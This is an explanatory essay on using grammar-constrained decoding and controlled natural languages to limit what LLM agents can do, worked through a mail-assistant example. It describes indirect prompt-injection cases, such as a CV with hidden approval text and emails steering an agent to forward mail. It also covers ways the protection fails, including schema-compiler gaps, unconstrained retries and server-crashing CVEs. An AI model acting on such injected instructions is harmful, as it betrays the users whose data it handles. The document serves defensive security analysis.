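# Grammar-constrained decoding and controlled natural languages as limits on what an LLM agent can be made to do

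## Agents, commands and adversarial input

A large language model is a program that takes a text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. On its own it only produces text. An agent is a language model in a loop with other software, which carries out the commands the model writes (such as sending an email, querying a database or deleting a file) and feeds the results back to the model.

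Grammar-constrained decoding limits what a model can output. A developer defines the valid commands, and at each step the software running the model assigns zero probability to any token that could not lead to one of them. A controlled natural language, a restricted version of English or another language with a fixed vocabulary and syntax, can impose the same limit with commands that read like ordinary sentences.

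Developers wanted grammar-constrained output mainly for reliability, because a program that expects a date and a name breaks when it gets a paragraph of chat. Some people now recommend it for security as well, reasoning that no email can make an agent transfer money if the agent has no command for doing so. That may be right, but attackers can adapt their misleading emails to the commands the agent does have.

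### How text becomes a tool call

A tool is a function in the surrounding program that the developer offers to the model. A tool call is model output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs the matching code; the application sends the result back to the model; and the model returns an answer or another call. The model never executes anything itself. The application decides whether to run a call that the model has requested, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out.

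The model's input on the second trip matters most for security. It contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's earlier call and the tool's output, which may be a web page or a stranger's email. Software keeps these as separate messages, each with a role such as "user" or "tool", and then joins them into a single string. In the format that OpenAI documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models, special tokens mark where each message starts and which role it has. The format ranks the roles from most to least authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

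So the stranger's email is supposed to rank lowest, but the ranking is a habit the model learned in training, and nothing else in the system enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the habit holds. They wrapped neutral snippets of text in each role's tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect the effect of the tags alone. Then they ran the probe over an ordinary conversation. It classified the model's reasoning as reasoning, and its reading barely changed when they deleted all the tags or wrapped the whole conversation in "user" tags. A passage's writing style affected the reading more than its tags did. In a separate test with a coding agent, they framed a planted command in 212 ways, and the more strongly the command registered as user text, the more often the agent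 carried it out.

Older systems have had this problem too. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so that a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar problem in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A parameterised query prevents this by telling the database in advance which part is data, and the database will not execute that part whatever it contains. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get an equivalent, because a model does not separate data from instructions when it predicts the next token.

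### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Adversarial input is text written to make an agent act against its user or operator. Prompt injection occurs when the agent treats such text as instructions.

An injection is direct if the attacker types it into the application. In Willison's *Prompt injection* (2023), a developer's prompt asks for a French translation of whatever the user enters, and the user enters an instruction to do something else. An injection is indirect if it arrives in data that the agent reads. In David C's example, a job candidate with no access to the recruiter's screening software hides text in a CV telling the software to approve the candidate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both, but the distinction matters for an agent that handles mail, because anyone who knows the user's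 address can use the indirect route.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which frustrates Willison (2024), who gave prompt injection its name. In his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak tries to get past the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection exploits an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. The user typically wants the forbidden output in a jailbreak but is the victim in an indirect injection. An attacker can combine the two, but a narrow command language affects them differently. A jailbreak usually aims to produce text that the model should not write, and an agent limited to a short list of fixed commands has little room to write it.

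Studies define a successful injection differently, and success rates vary with the definition. *ToolFence* (2026) counts text that enters as task data and changes the agent's later tool calls or their arguments. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) excludes attacks that only corrupt the agent's written answer, such as a false summary of an email, because these cause no tool call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if an unauthorised call runs, so an agent may read the attacker's text, and even propose the attacker's command, without this counting as a breach.

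### A mail assistant with 141 commands

A small example will serve throughout. A mail assistant looks after an inbox of 20 messages and an address book of five contacts. Its grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings it may emit, is this:

```
COMMAND  →  "read " N  |  "archive " N  |  "forward " N " to " CONTACT  |  "stop"
N        →  "1" | "2" | ... | "20"
CONTACT  →  "Anna" | "Ben" | "Carla" | "Dev" | "Eva"
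```

The vertical bar means "or". Each command comes from choosing one of the four alternatives for COMMAND and replacing any N or CONTACT in it with one of its values. The set of all strings produced this way is the command language of the grammar, written L(G). It has 141 members: 20 read commands, 20 archive commands, 20 × 5 = 100 forward commands, and one stop command.

The assistant cannot delete a message, because no string in L(G) means "delete". It also cannot write its own messages or send anything to an address outside the five. Costa and colleagues describe a malicious email that tells an agent to send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker's address. No wording of that email could make the mail assistant comply, because it has no command for sending to that address. But the grammar limits only individual commands, and an agent issues many. It allows all 141¹⁰ possible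 sequences of ten commands.

Commercial systems work on the same principle with larger languages. OpenAI lets developers define a tool's arguments with a schema (a list of fields and their types) or a grammar, and advises them in its guide to make invalid states impossible to express. The guide's weather tool restricts the temperature unit to Celsius or Fahrenheit but accepts any string as the location. The mail assistant has no such free field, so it is stricter than most agents in use and gives the restriction a more favorable test than they would.

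### Who controls what

Whether an attack is possible depends on which parts of the system the attacker can touch. For the mail assistant the usual assumptions look like this:

| Part | Who sets it | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | Nothing, unless the user pastes in text from elsewhere |
| The messages in the inbox | Whoever sent them | Write anything in them |
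| The grammar | The developer | Nothing |
| The tools | The developer | Nothing to the code, but "read" returns the attacker's text |
| The choice of command | The model | Influence it through the text that the model reads |

Studies of agent security mostly assume that the attacker does not control the model or the user's request. Costa and colleagues also trust the system message and the tool descriptions, but let the attacker tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) lets the attacker control only the body of a retrieved email or file. ToolFence assumes that the attacker also cannot alter the software that decides which calls to run, but can steer both the choice of tool and the arguments.

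*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) goes further by giving its strongest attacker a fully compromised model, which follows injected instructions with probability 1. This assumption is pessimistic about present models but useful for judging a grammar, because any protection must then come from the grammar and the software around it rather than from the model.

Some of the table's trust assumptions do not always hold. Users paste in text they have not read closely, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, and in some applications, such as a shop's customer chatbot, the user may be the attacker. A grammar can also come from a third party. Most of what follows, though, assumes that the request and the grammar can be trusted and the inbox cannot.

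### Three things that "restricts" can mean

Someone who says that a grammar restricts an agent may be making any of three claims:

1. Every output is well formed, so the receiving program can parse it.
2. No output lies outside the permitted set.
3. The command that the agent chose is the one that the user wanted.

OpenAI's own products show that one of these claims can hold while another fails. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, an older feature called JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, a common data format, so the fields may be the wrong ones. The newer feature also makes the output match the developer's schema. Even with this feature, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) warns that the model may still make mistakes in the values it fills in.

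The mail assistant's grammar permits many commands that the user has not authorised. Let A(u) be the set of commands that a user's request u authorises. The grammar ensures that each command lies in L(G), but the user needs it to lie in A(u), which is usually much smaller. Suppose the request is "archive the newsletters", and messages 4, 9 and 15 are newsletters. The assistant may reasonably read any of the 20 messages, since it has to find out which ones are newsletters, archive those three, and stop. That makes 20 + 3 + 1 = 24 authorised commands. The grammar also permits 117 others, which archive one of the remaining 17 messages or forward any message to anyone.

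*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* adopts roughly this standard for commands that have effects. Each such command must match what the user's request authorises, and that request is the only trusted statement of the user's intent.

A(u) can sometimes be computed from the request alone and used as the grammar. But the request "archive the newsletters" does not mention 4, 9 or 15, and the agent can learn those numbers only from the inbox, which is where the attacker writes. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* makes the general point that many legitimate arguments become available only at run time, so a defence cannot simply forbid data from influencing commands. Other requests leave A(u) unclear even to an honest reader, such as Agent-Sentry's example of "pay the bill" when several invoices are waiting.

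An agent can miss A(u) even without an attacker, because models misread requests. An attacker causes misses deliberately and picks the worst ones. The sections below therefore test each of the three claims against adversarial input, where a guarantee has to hold for every text an attacker might write, not just on average.

### Optimists and sceptics

The blog post *Prompt Fuzzing is Pointless* proposes using a grammar to make a model "incapable of misbehaving". Most sceptics would grant its premise that instructions and training only shift the probabilities of tokens, so a persistent attacker will eventually get the output he wants. A grammar prevents the model from sampling the dangerous tokens at all. The post's example is a calculator tool whose host program runs any expression it receives as Python code. A fake model server sends the program code that writes a file. A grammar that allows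 only numbers, arithmetic operators and brackets excludes that code.

The post states an opinion and illustrates it with a demonstration that involves no language model and no measurements. A fake server would not apply the grammar to its own output, so the host program has to stop it by checking the expression before running it, which the post also recommends. The calculator is a favorable example, because evaluating simple arithmetic is about as harmless as an action gets, and nearly everything the grammar permits is therefore harmless. The same is not true of the mail assistant, since 100 of its 141 commands send somebody's correspondence to somebody else.

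Some defenders of the optimistic view are more careful. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes exposing to the agent only the tools that the current step needs. If an injection targets a tool that is not exposed, the attack fails "independent of injection phrasing". This guarantee is true by construction and useful, but it doesn't cover what an attacker could do with the remaining tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call an agent that only selects from predefined actions immune to prompt injection if no results from those actions flow back to the agent. The mail assistant fails this condition when it reads a message, because the message's text is returned to the agent.

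David C takes the sceptical position. He regards a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can induce to act on his behalf. In his view, an attacker can coerce an agent into calling its tools, so designers should plan for the worst the attacker could do with direct access to them. He still recommends limiting an agent's actions with ordinary, deterministic software, but his test depends mainly on what the permitted commands can do. An attacker at the mail assistant's keyboard, with all 141 commands available, could forward a salary letter to a colleague or archive a bank's fraud warning before the user sees it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise advises designers to ask what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to use, as well as whether they can block the text.

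Some evidence supports the sceptics. Costa and colleagues built constrained decoding into their agent as one component, and tested several designs, including their own, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injection attacks. With suitable policies (rules about which calls may run, checked by ordinary software), their system stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without policy checks, every design allowed practical injections.

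*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 attack scenarios. Five of them, which involved high-privilege or destructive actions such as mass deletion of email, never succeeded at any depth or framing in two of its studies. Injected requests to forward email succeeded more often. Five scenarios are not many, some of them had benign outcomes, and the paper cautions that the pattern may not hold under other conditions. If it does hold, a developer who removes "delete" from the grammar but keeps "forward" has kept the command that an attacker is more likely to get the model to issue.

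## How constrained decoding blocks tokens, and what it guarantees

The mail assistant cannot delete a message because a program called a grammar engine restricts every token the model emits. The engine uses only the grammar and the part of the command written so far. It does not read the prompt, the inbox or the request, so an attacker who can only write emails cannot influence it directly.

### One decoding step

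Suppose the assistant has produced "forward 1" so far. The engine tracks how far this text has advanced through the grammar in a record called the parser state. The text can continue with another digit, because messages 10 to 19 exist, or with the word "to", because message 1 exists. After "forward 2", the only digit allowed is 0, and after "forward 3", no digit is allowed.

The general rule is that a token must leave the command completable. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of valid tokens after a text x in this way, where xvy means x, then the token v, then some further text y, which may be empty:

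```
V(x) = { v : xvy ∈ L(G) for some string y }
```

Models also have a special token that ends the output. The engine allows it only when x is a complete command, so the assistant can stop after "archive 1" but not after "forward 1".

Meanwhile the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in the Llama 3 models. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before it does, the engine applies a mask, a list with a yes or a no for every token. In the account that Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, give, the mask sets the logit of every invalid token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. If p is the model's own distribution and q the masked one, then:

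```
q(v | x) = p(v | x) / m(x)    if v is in V(x)
q(v | x) = 0                  otherwise

where m(x) = the sum of p(t | x) over all tokens t in V(x)
```

The quantity m(x) is the total probability the model assigned to valid tokens. Dividing each valid token's probability by m(x), which is called renormalisation, makes these probabilities sum to one without changing their ratios. A sampler then picks a token from q, the engine updates its parser state, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks the end token.

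The effect can be large. Say the assistant has just read a suspicious email and its model would rather refuse than act. These invented figures give the probabilities for the start of its next output, with "read" so unlikely that it drops out:

| Start of the output | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, such as "I can't" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "forward" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "archive" | 0.02 | 0.20 |
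| "stop" | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Here m(x) is 0.10, so each surviving probability grows tenfold. "Forward" is still three times as likely as "archive", but the assistant now forwards something in 60 percent of runs instead of 6 percent. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it goes from refusing every time to forwarding every time. (Grammars that leave no way to refuse get a section of their own below.)

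### Tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

A grammar's symbols are words, numbers and punctuation, but a model writes in tokens, whose boundaries differ. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives the example of a line of Python, "def foo(): pass", that arrives in tokens such as "d", "ef" and "oo(". The token "oo(" finishes the function's name and opens the bracket after it, so an engine that compared tokens with grammar symbols one for one would reject it. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that an engine must work out how tokens align with the grammar's symbols, or its masks will not be sound.

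Willard and Louf's library, Outlines, handles this with a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. Such a machine is sufficient for the mail assistant's 141 commands. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the machine can accept every token except "A". After ".2", it can accept only "42" and "1", since a second decimal point would break the pattern. Before generation begins, Outlines runs every token through the machine from every state and stores the results in an index, so during generation it only has to look up the current state.

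JSON and programming languages allow brackets inside brackets to any depth, and no fixed number of states can keep count of them. Engines for these languages add a stack, which records the structures still open, and the combination is called a pushdown automaton. Because the stack can grow without limit, no engine can list every possible stack in advance. XGrammar precomputes the answer for tokens whose validity depends only on the top of the stack and checks the others while the model runs. With Llama 3.1 and a grammar for JSON, Dong and colleagues found 1,134 tokens that needed this later check, under 1 percent of the vocabulary, and cut them to 120 by working out what can follow each rule. XGrammar also processes text byte by byte, because some tokens contain only part of a character.

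The number of states in such an automaton can grow exponentially when a grammar offers several ways to read the same text. *XGrammar-2* (2026), a successor aimed at agents, uses Earley parsing instead to avoid this. Li and colleagues do all the work that depends on the vocabulary in advance and cut the time to compute a mask to about 2 microseconds per token.

Shortcuts that make decoding faster can affect security. Syncode, another engine, considers only the first two grammar symbols that a token touches. According to Li and colleagues, this saves parsing at run time but lets some invalid tokens through. Letting invalid tokens through breaks the guarantee, while wrongly blocking a valid one would only make the engine somewhat less useful.

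### What the mask guarantees

Decoding starts from the empty text, which can be extended into a complete command. An exact mask gives a token nonzero probability only if the resulting text can still be extended into one, and it allows the end token only when the command is complete. The probability of a finished output outside L(G) is therefore zero.

The prompt affects p, and therefore which commands in L(G) the model is likely to output, but not which tokens the mask removes. The guarantee would therefore hold even for the fully compromised model that *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* assumes. Defences that rely on training the model to ignore injections cannot offer this. However, the argument depends on several assumptions about the software around the model.

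One assumption behind the guarantee is that generation finishes. Willard and Louf's sampling loop stops at the end token or after a fixed number of tokens. If it reaches that limit first, the output may be only the beginning of a command. Usually the receiving program will fail to parse it. But the beginning of "archive 17" is "archive 1", which is also a valid command, so an assistant that hits the limit between the two digits would archive the wrong message. The host program should check why generation stopped and not run any output that ended at the limit.

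The tool must also interpret the string as the grammar's author intended. If the grammar numbers messages from 1 and the mail program counts from 0, the grammar permits "archive 4", but the program archives the fifth message instead of the fourth. A later section covers Unix shells, which give ordinary-looking words many special meanings.

The engine also has to compute the right mask. Li and colleagues tested five engines on samples of Java, Go, SQL and JSON. Most scored above 99 percent, with exceptions such as Formatron, which handled only about 67 percent of the SQL samples because it rejected a common way of naming columns. These scores are better evidence of usefulness than of security, because the programming-language samples were all valid and could only reveal an engine blocking something it should have allowed. Only the JSON test also included strings an engine should reject.

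### Schemas that the compiler does not fully enforce

Most developers write a JSON Schema rather than a grammar, and a compiler in the engine translates the schema into one. If the compiler drops one of the schema's rules, the engine allows output that the schema forbids.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, looked for this with the official JSON Schema test suite. It has 45 categories of test, each for one feature of the schema language, such as required fields, and it labels each sample as valid or invalid. They counted the categories in which each engine failed at least once:

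| Engine | Could not compile the schema | Blocked valid output | Let invalid output through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but often enforced less than the schema required. The other three more often stopped with an error, which a developer would notice. A category appears in the table if even one of its cases failed, and the test suite deliberately covers features that few real schemas use. The tested versions date from early 2025. XGrammar processed every JSON sample correctly in Li and colleagues' later test, but that test used different samples, so it does not show that the earlier failures have been fixed.

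A dropped rule is easy to miss in ordinary testing because the model usually follows the schema anyway. On the benchmark's function-calling schemas, a small Llama model produced compliant output 90 percent of the time with no mask. Geng and colleagues observe that an engine with missing constraints in effect leaves the job to the model. That may be tolerable for a program that extracts dates from invoices, but in an agent that reads strangers' email, an attacker can influence the model. A developer who relies on a schema to block a certain recipient should therefore test the engine with that recipient directly, not just with ordinary requests.

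The commercial services that Geng and colleagues tested were stricter about which schemas they accepted. OpenAI's service accepted 89 percent of the function-calling schemas but only 9 percent of a collection of large schemas with 100 to 500 fields, and all outputs complied in both cases. Google's Gemini accepted 86 percent of the function-calling schemas, also with full compliance, but less than 1 percent of the schemas in six of the eight collections. Geng and colleagues conclude that both companies implemented only the features they could enforce reliably. Rejecting a schema is better for security than accepting it without fully enforcing it, because the developer learns at once that the service will not enforce a rule. Both services may well support more features by now.

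All of OpenAI's features, from JSON mode to tool grammars, enforce the form of an output but not the correctness of its values. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes token masks as routine for function calls, JSON extraction and agent actions on servers that developers run themselves. According to *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two common programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, both offer XGrammar, and SGLang also offers Outlines. So a developer's choice of serving program can determine which compiler translates the schema.

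### Published vulnerabilities

Security databases record several vulnerabilities in XGrammar and vLLM, including three ways to overload or crash a server. In the first, XGrammar kept every compiled grammar in memory without limit. According to OSV (2025), a database of flaws in open-source software, a client could fill a server's memory by sending many small requests, each with a different schema. vLLM had the same problem because it uses XGrammar by default for structured output (GitLab, *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache*, 2025). The developers added a limit.

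A few months later, OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) reported that XGrammar 0.1.23 processed grammars of more than 100,000 characters so slowly that a client could tie up a provider's machines. Version 0.1.24 fixed this. Miggo, a security company, describes the remaining flaw, in which a misspelled type in a schema ("stsring" for "string") caused an error in XGrammar that vLLM did not handle. Corgea's *vLLM DOS* lists what appears to be the same problem.

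An attacker has to submit a schema to exploit any of the three flaws, which the sender of an email cannot do. All three stop the server from working rather than let a forbidden token through. An undiscovered flaw that does let one through could still exist, and gaps in schema compilers already let forbidden strings through without any attack on the engine.

### Masks and validators

A developer can enforce the same restriction without changing the model's probabilities. The model generates text freely, and a validator, an ordinary program, parses the result and discards it if it is outside L(G). Both the mask and the validator block an attacker's "delete 4", which is outside L(G), but allow "forward 4 to Ben", which is in it. The mask excludes exactly the same strings as a correct validator, so its advantage is reliability, because the application gets a usable command every time.

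Constrained decoding is more useful the less often the model would follow the grammar without it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to write test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts fitted the grammar. At that rate, a validator would discard about 250 attempts for each one it accepted.

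The two methods can still lead to different behaviour. In the reluctant mail assistant example, a validator would reject nine outputs in ten because they are refusals. If the application retries until an output passes, it produces the same 60, 20 and 20 percent split as the mask, assuming that each of the three openings always leads to a complete command. If it gives up after one rejection, the assistant forwards mail in only 6 percent of runs. Giving up is considerably safer when the model was right to refuse, but a nuisance when it had no good reason to.

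A developer can use both constrained decoding and a validator. A validator with its own parser can also catch invalid strings that a faulty engine or an incomplete schema compiler let through, but it would not catch an "archive 1" that should have been "archive 17".

Constrained decoding makes output more reliable, especially for weak models. Li and colleagues asked three small models for JSON and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Masking with each task's schema raised the score from 55.6 to 68.7 percent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from 28.3 to 56.6 percent for a Gemma model with 270 million. A Qwen model that started at 64.7 percent gained only three points.

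Output can still have wrong content in the right form after masking. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores whether an output fits the schema separately from whether its values are correct. Ten apparent content errors were only differences in formatting, such as capital letters and hyphens, but 13 were real. For function calls, the content score measures only whether the model chose the right function and supplied the required arguments, so a call that emails the wrong person would get full marks.

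### NVIDIA's Bash experiment

Bash is the command language of most Linux systems, and an agent with access to it can read files, delete them and open network connections. NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* tested 13 small models on 299 command-line tasks, with and without grammars. A program built the grammars from the commands' help texts. With grammars, the average pass rate rose from 62.5 to 75.2 percent. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 16.7 to 59.2 percent, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose only one point from 74.6 percent.

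Across 3,887 model-task pairs, the new method fixed 676 failures but caused 181 new ones. On tasks with loops, background jobs and chained commands, the average pass rate fell from 69.4 to 69.0 percent because the grammars for these were either too strict or too loose to help.

Some of the improvement in these results may come from retries rather than masking. After each masked generation, a separate parser checked the command. If it found a syntax error, the system passed the error message to the model and let it try again without the grammar. This retry also removes the guarantee, since a model can write anything without a grammar. That is harmless in a benchmark, but in an agent that reads untrusted text, an attacker who could provoke a syntax error might obtain an unrestricted command.

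The experiment measured task success, and none of the reported results involves text written to mislead the model. NVIDIA also notes that its grammars do not prove that an accepted command is safe. In one of its examples, a model with 360 million parameters had to read file names from a list and delete the files. It correctly wrote the first half of the command, up to the symbol that passes the list to a second program, but its top-ranked next token was a line break, which would have left the command unfinished. The mask excluded the line break, and the top-ranked of the 37 remaining tokens began "xargs", the program the task required. Deleting the files was the assigned task, but the mask would have had the same effect if the instruction had come from an attacker.

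### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask blocks tokens based only on whether they can lead to a valid string. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete one, which can badly skew the result. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a Mixtral model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, about 90 percent of its outputs ended in 1. With a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1, the share fell to 30 percent.

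The problem arises at the first digit, where 0 and 1 are both valid and the model assigns them about equal probability, so the mask blocks neither. But after a 0, the only valid completion is 00000, which does not end in 1. Özgü and colleagues analyze the same grammar for a model that assigns all strings equal probability. The string 00000 should have probability 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

A faithful method would keep the model's relative preferences among complete valid strings. If P(w) is the model's probability for a whole string w, the faithful distribution is:

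```
Q(w) = P(w) / (the sum of P(w') over all w' in L(G))    for w in L(G)
```

To sample from Q one token at a time, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing unconstrained after that token, produces a string in L(G). Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. Computing it exactly is intractable in general. The mask replaces any nonzero value with 1.

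For example, suppose an injected instruction asks the mail assistant to forward message 3 to Frank, who is not in the address book. The model gives probability 0.5 to "stop" and 0.5 to "forward", which it always continues with "3 to". It then gives "Frank" 0.99 and "Anna" 0.01. The mask removes "Frank", which raises the probability of "Anna" to 1. This keeps the message from the attacker, but in half of all runs the assistant sends it to Anna, a colleague who should not see it. Under the faithful distribution, "forward 3 to Anna" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 against 0.5 for "stop", so the assistant would send her the message in about 1 percent of runs. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any grammar that lets a model begin a command and then blocks its most likely continuation.

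*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a single step, it equals log(1/m(x)), which is 3.3 bits in the refusal example and 6.6 bits at the point where the mask removes Frank. These amounts add up over the steps of an output. A very low m(x) means the model would probably have written something the grammar excludes. A host program could treat this as a warning and ask the user before running the command.

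Masking can improve a model's accuracy or reduce it. Geng and colleagues tested four engines on three reasoning tasks and found accuracy equal to or better than unconstrained generation in every case. On school mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 80.1 percent to between 81.6 and 83.8 percent. They also note that if the grammar forbids commas, a model that would otherwise write "89,000" may produce "890000" instead. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can drop significantly when an engine forces the model to split words into unfamiliar tokens.

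Several methods bring the output closer to Q and keep every string inside L(G). Park and colleagues' algorithm records which beginnings can't be extended to a valid string and lowers their weight in later attempts, but it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues take a masked output, replace its ending with a new one generated under the mask, and decide whether to keep the result by comparing the model's probabilities for the two versions. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate, from the parser state, how likely each token is to end in a valid string. Their method reduces the divergence from Q to between a fifth and a quarter of what plain masking produces, and generation takes at most 1.25 times as long.

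Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a fast method to draft several tokens at once, which the main model then checks. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* uses the grammar to draft the predictable parts, such as quotation marks and field names, and accepts these without using the model's probabilities. The output still fits the grammar, but its distribution differs from that of ordinary masking.

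The corrections help security in cases like Frank's, where the injected instruction is for something outside the grammar and the mask would divert the model to some permitted command. They don't help when the injected instruction is for a permitted command. For example, if an email has led the model to favor sending message 4 to Ben, a faithful sampler will send it to him.

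## Controlled natural languages as command languages

The mail assistant's commands are already close to English. If the developer adds one word to the grammar, "forward 4 to Ben" becomes "forward message 4 to Ben", and any English speaker can read every command. The language still has 141 commands with the same effects, so the assistant can do exactly what it could before. Developers choose English-like commands because a language model may translate requests into them more accurately and a person may find them easier to check.

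### What makes a natural language controlled

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 controlled versions of English, the oldest from 1930. It defines a controlled natural language as one deliberately constructed from a single natural language by restricting vocabulary, syntax or meanings, which speakers of the original language can still largely understand.

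Many of these languages serve only human readers. In 1971 Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, introduced a version of English with 800 to 1,000 words so that mechanics around the world could read its service manuals. It dropped the language in 1982, partly because it could not enforce rules such as "Avoid long and complicated sentences". Attempto Controlled English, an academic language from 1996, has rules that a program can apply to translate each sentence into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their relations. One sentence it can translate is "Every continent that is not Antarctica contains at least 2 countries".

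Kuhn rates languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Precision matters most for commands:

| Class | What a program can do with a sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Cannot interpret it reliably, because nearly every sentence is vague | Ordinary English |
| P2 | Still cannot interpret it reliably, though there is less ambiguity | The phrases of US air traffic controllers |
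| P3 | Interprets it reliably, with help from heuristics, background knowledge or the user | Ford's language for assembly instructions |
| P4 | Parses it into logic by fixed rules, but may need added assumptions to draw conclusions | Attempto Controlled English |
| P5 | Derives exactly one fully specified meaning | A language with a few patterns such as "Every A is a B" |

A token mask needs a formal grammar, which Kuhn's definitions guarantee only for precision classes P4 and P5. Attempto falls short of P5 because its definition leaves open some questions about plurals and modal verbs. The mail assistant's language would probably rate P5, but it can express very little. Across Kuhn's 100 languages, the more precise ones tend to be less expressive and less natural.

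### One request with two readings

Suppose the user writes "archive the messages that mention the budget and the newsletters". This could mean two things, and a controlled language in the style of Attempto has a different wording for each:

1. Archive every message that mentions the budget. Archive every newsletter.
2. Archive every message that mentions the budget and that mentions the newsletters.

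The second "that" in version 2 shows that both conditions apply to the same message. Each version has one reading, but the grammar can't determine which version the user meant, so either the user has to choose or a model has to predict the choice.

Even the right version leaves open which emails count as newsletters. Kuhn deliberately excludes the problem of matching words to things in the world from his precision scale. A stranger who makes an ordinary email look like a newsletter can get it archived by an unambiguous command. He would have a harder time hiding a bank's fraud warning, because he doesn't write the bank's emails, but he might still control whether his own messages are kept or discarded.

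Ambiguity does make agents less predictable when nobody is attacking them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on identical tasks and compared their tool calls. The arguments in those calls were 28 percent less consistent when task descriptions were ambiguous than when they were structured, and this effect was stronger than that of the choice of model. About 60 percent of the divergence began in the first two steps. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), agents succeeded more consistently across repeated runs when instructions were rewritten to spell out what counted as success. That experiment clarified the tasks without restricting the language, so careful ordinary English can provide some of the benefit.

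### When people write the controlled language

A developer can require people to write their requests in the controlled language. A parser then converts each valid sentence into a command, always the same one for the same sentence, and rejects everything else. No language model has to interpret the request, so an attacker has no model to manipulate through its wording. Ford's engineers write instructions this way, such as "Apply grease to rubber O-ring and core opening", and a parser checks that each one follows the rules.

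The drawback is that people have to learn the language. Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) illustrate this in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*. They tested three systems on 66 instructions to robots, many phrased as questions or polite requests. A grammar-based parser matched the reference command exactly in 14 cases and failed on 19 because of unexpected words. A language model trained on similar instructions matched 24. The same model matched 32 when they added a grammar check that returned error messages and let it try again.

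The combined system still failed on 16 requests, but returned an empty command for each, so the robot would do nothing. The other 18 outputs were valid commands that differed from the reference, which the grammar check could not catch. With only 66 requests, the exact rates could easily differ elsewhere.

Some systems don't require users to learn the controlled language. In Drafter, an older system that Kuhn describes, users build a sentence by choosing from the options for each gap, so they can't write an invalid one. Air traffic control is less strict, and controllers switch to ordinary English when no standard phrase fits. That works between people, but a command language with the same exception would no longer limit anything.

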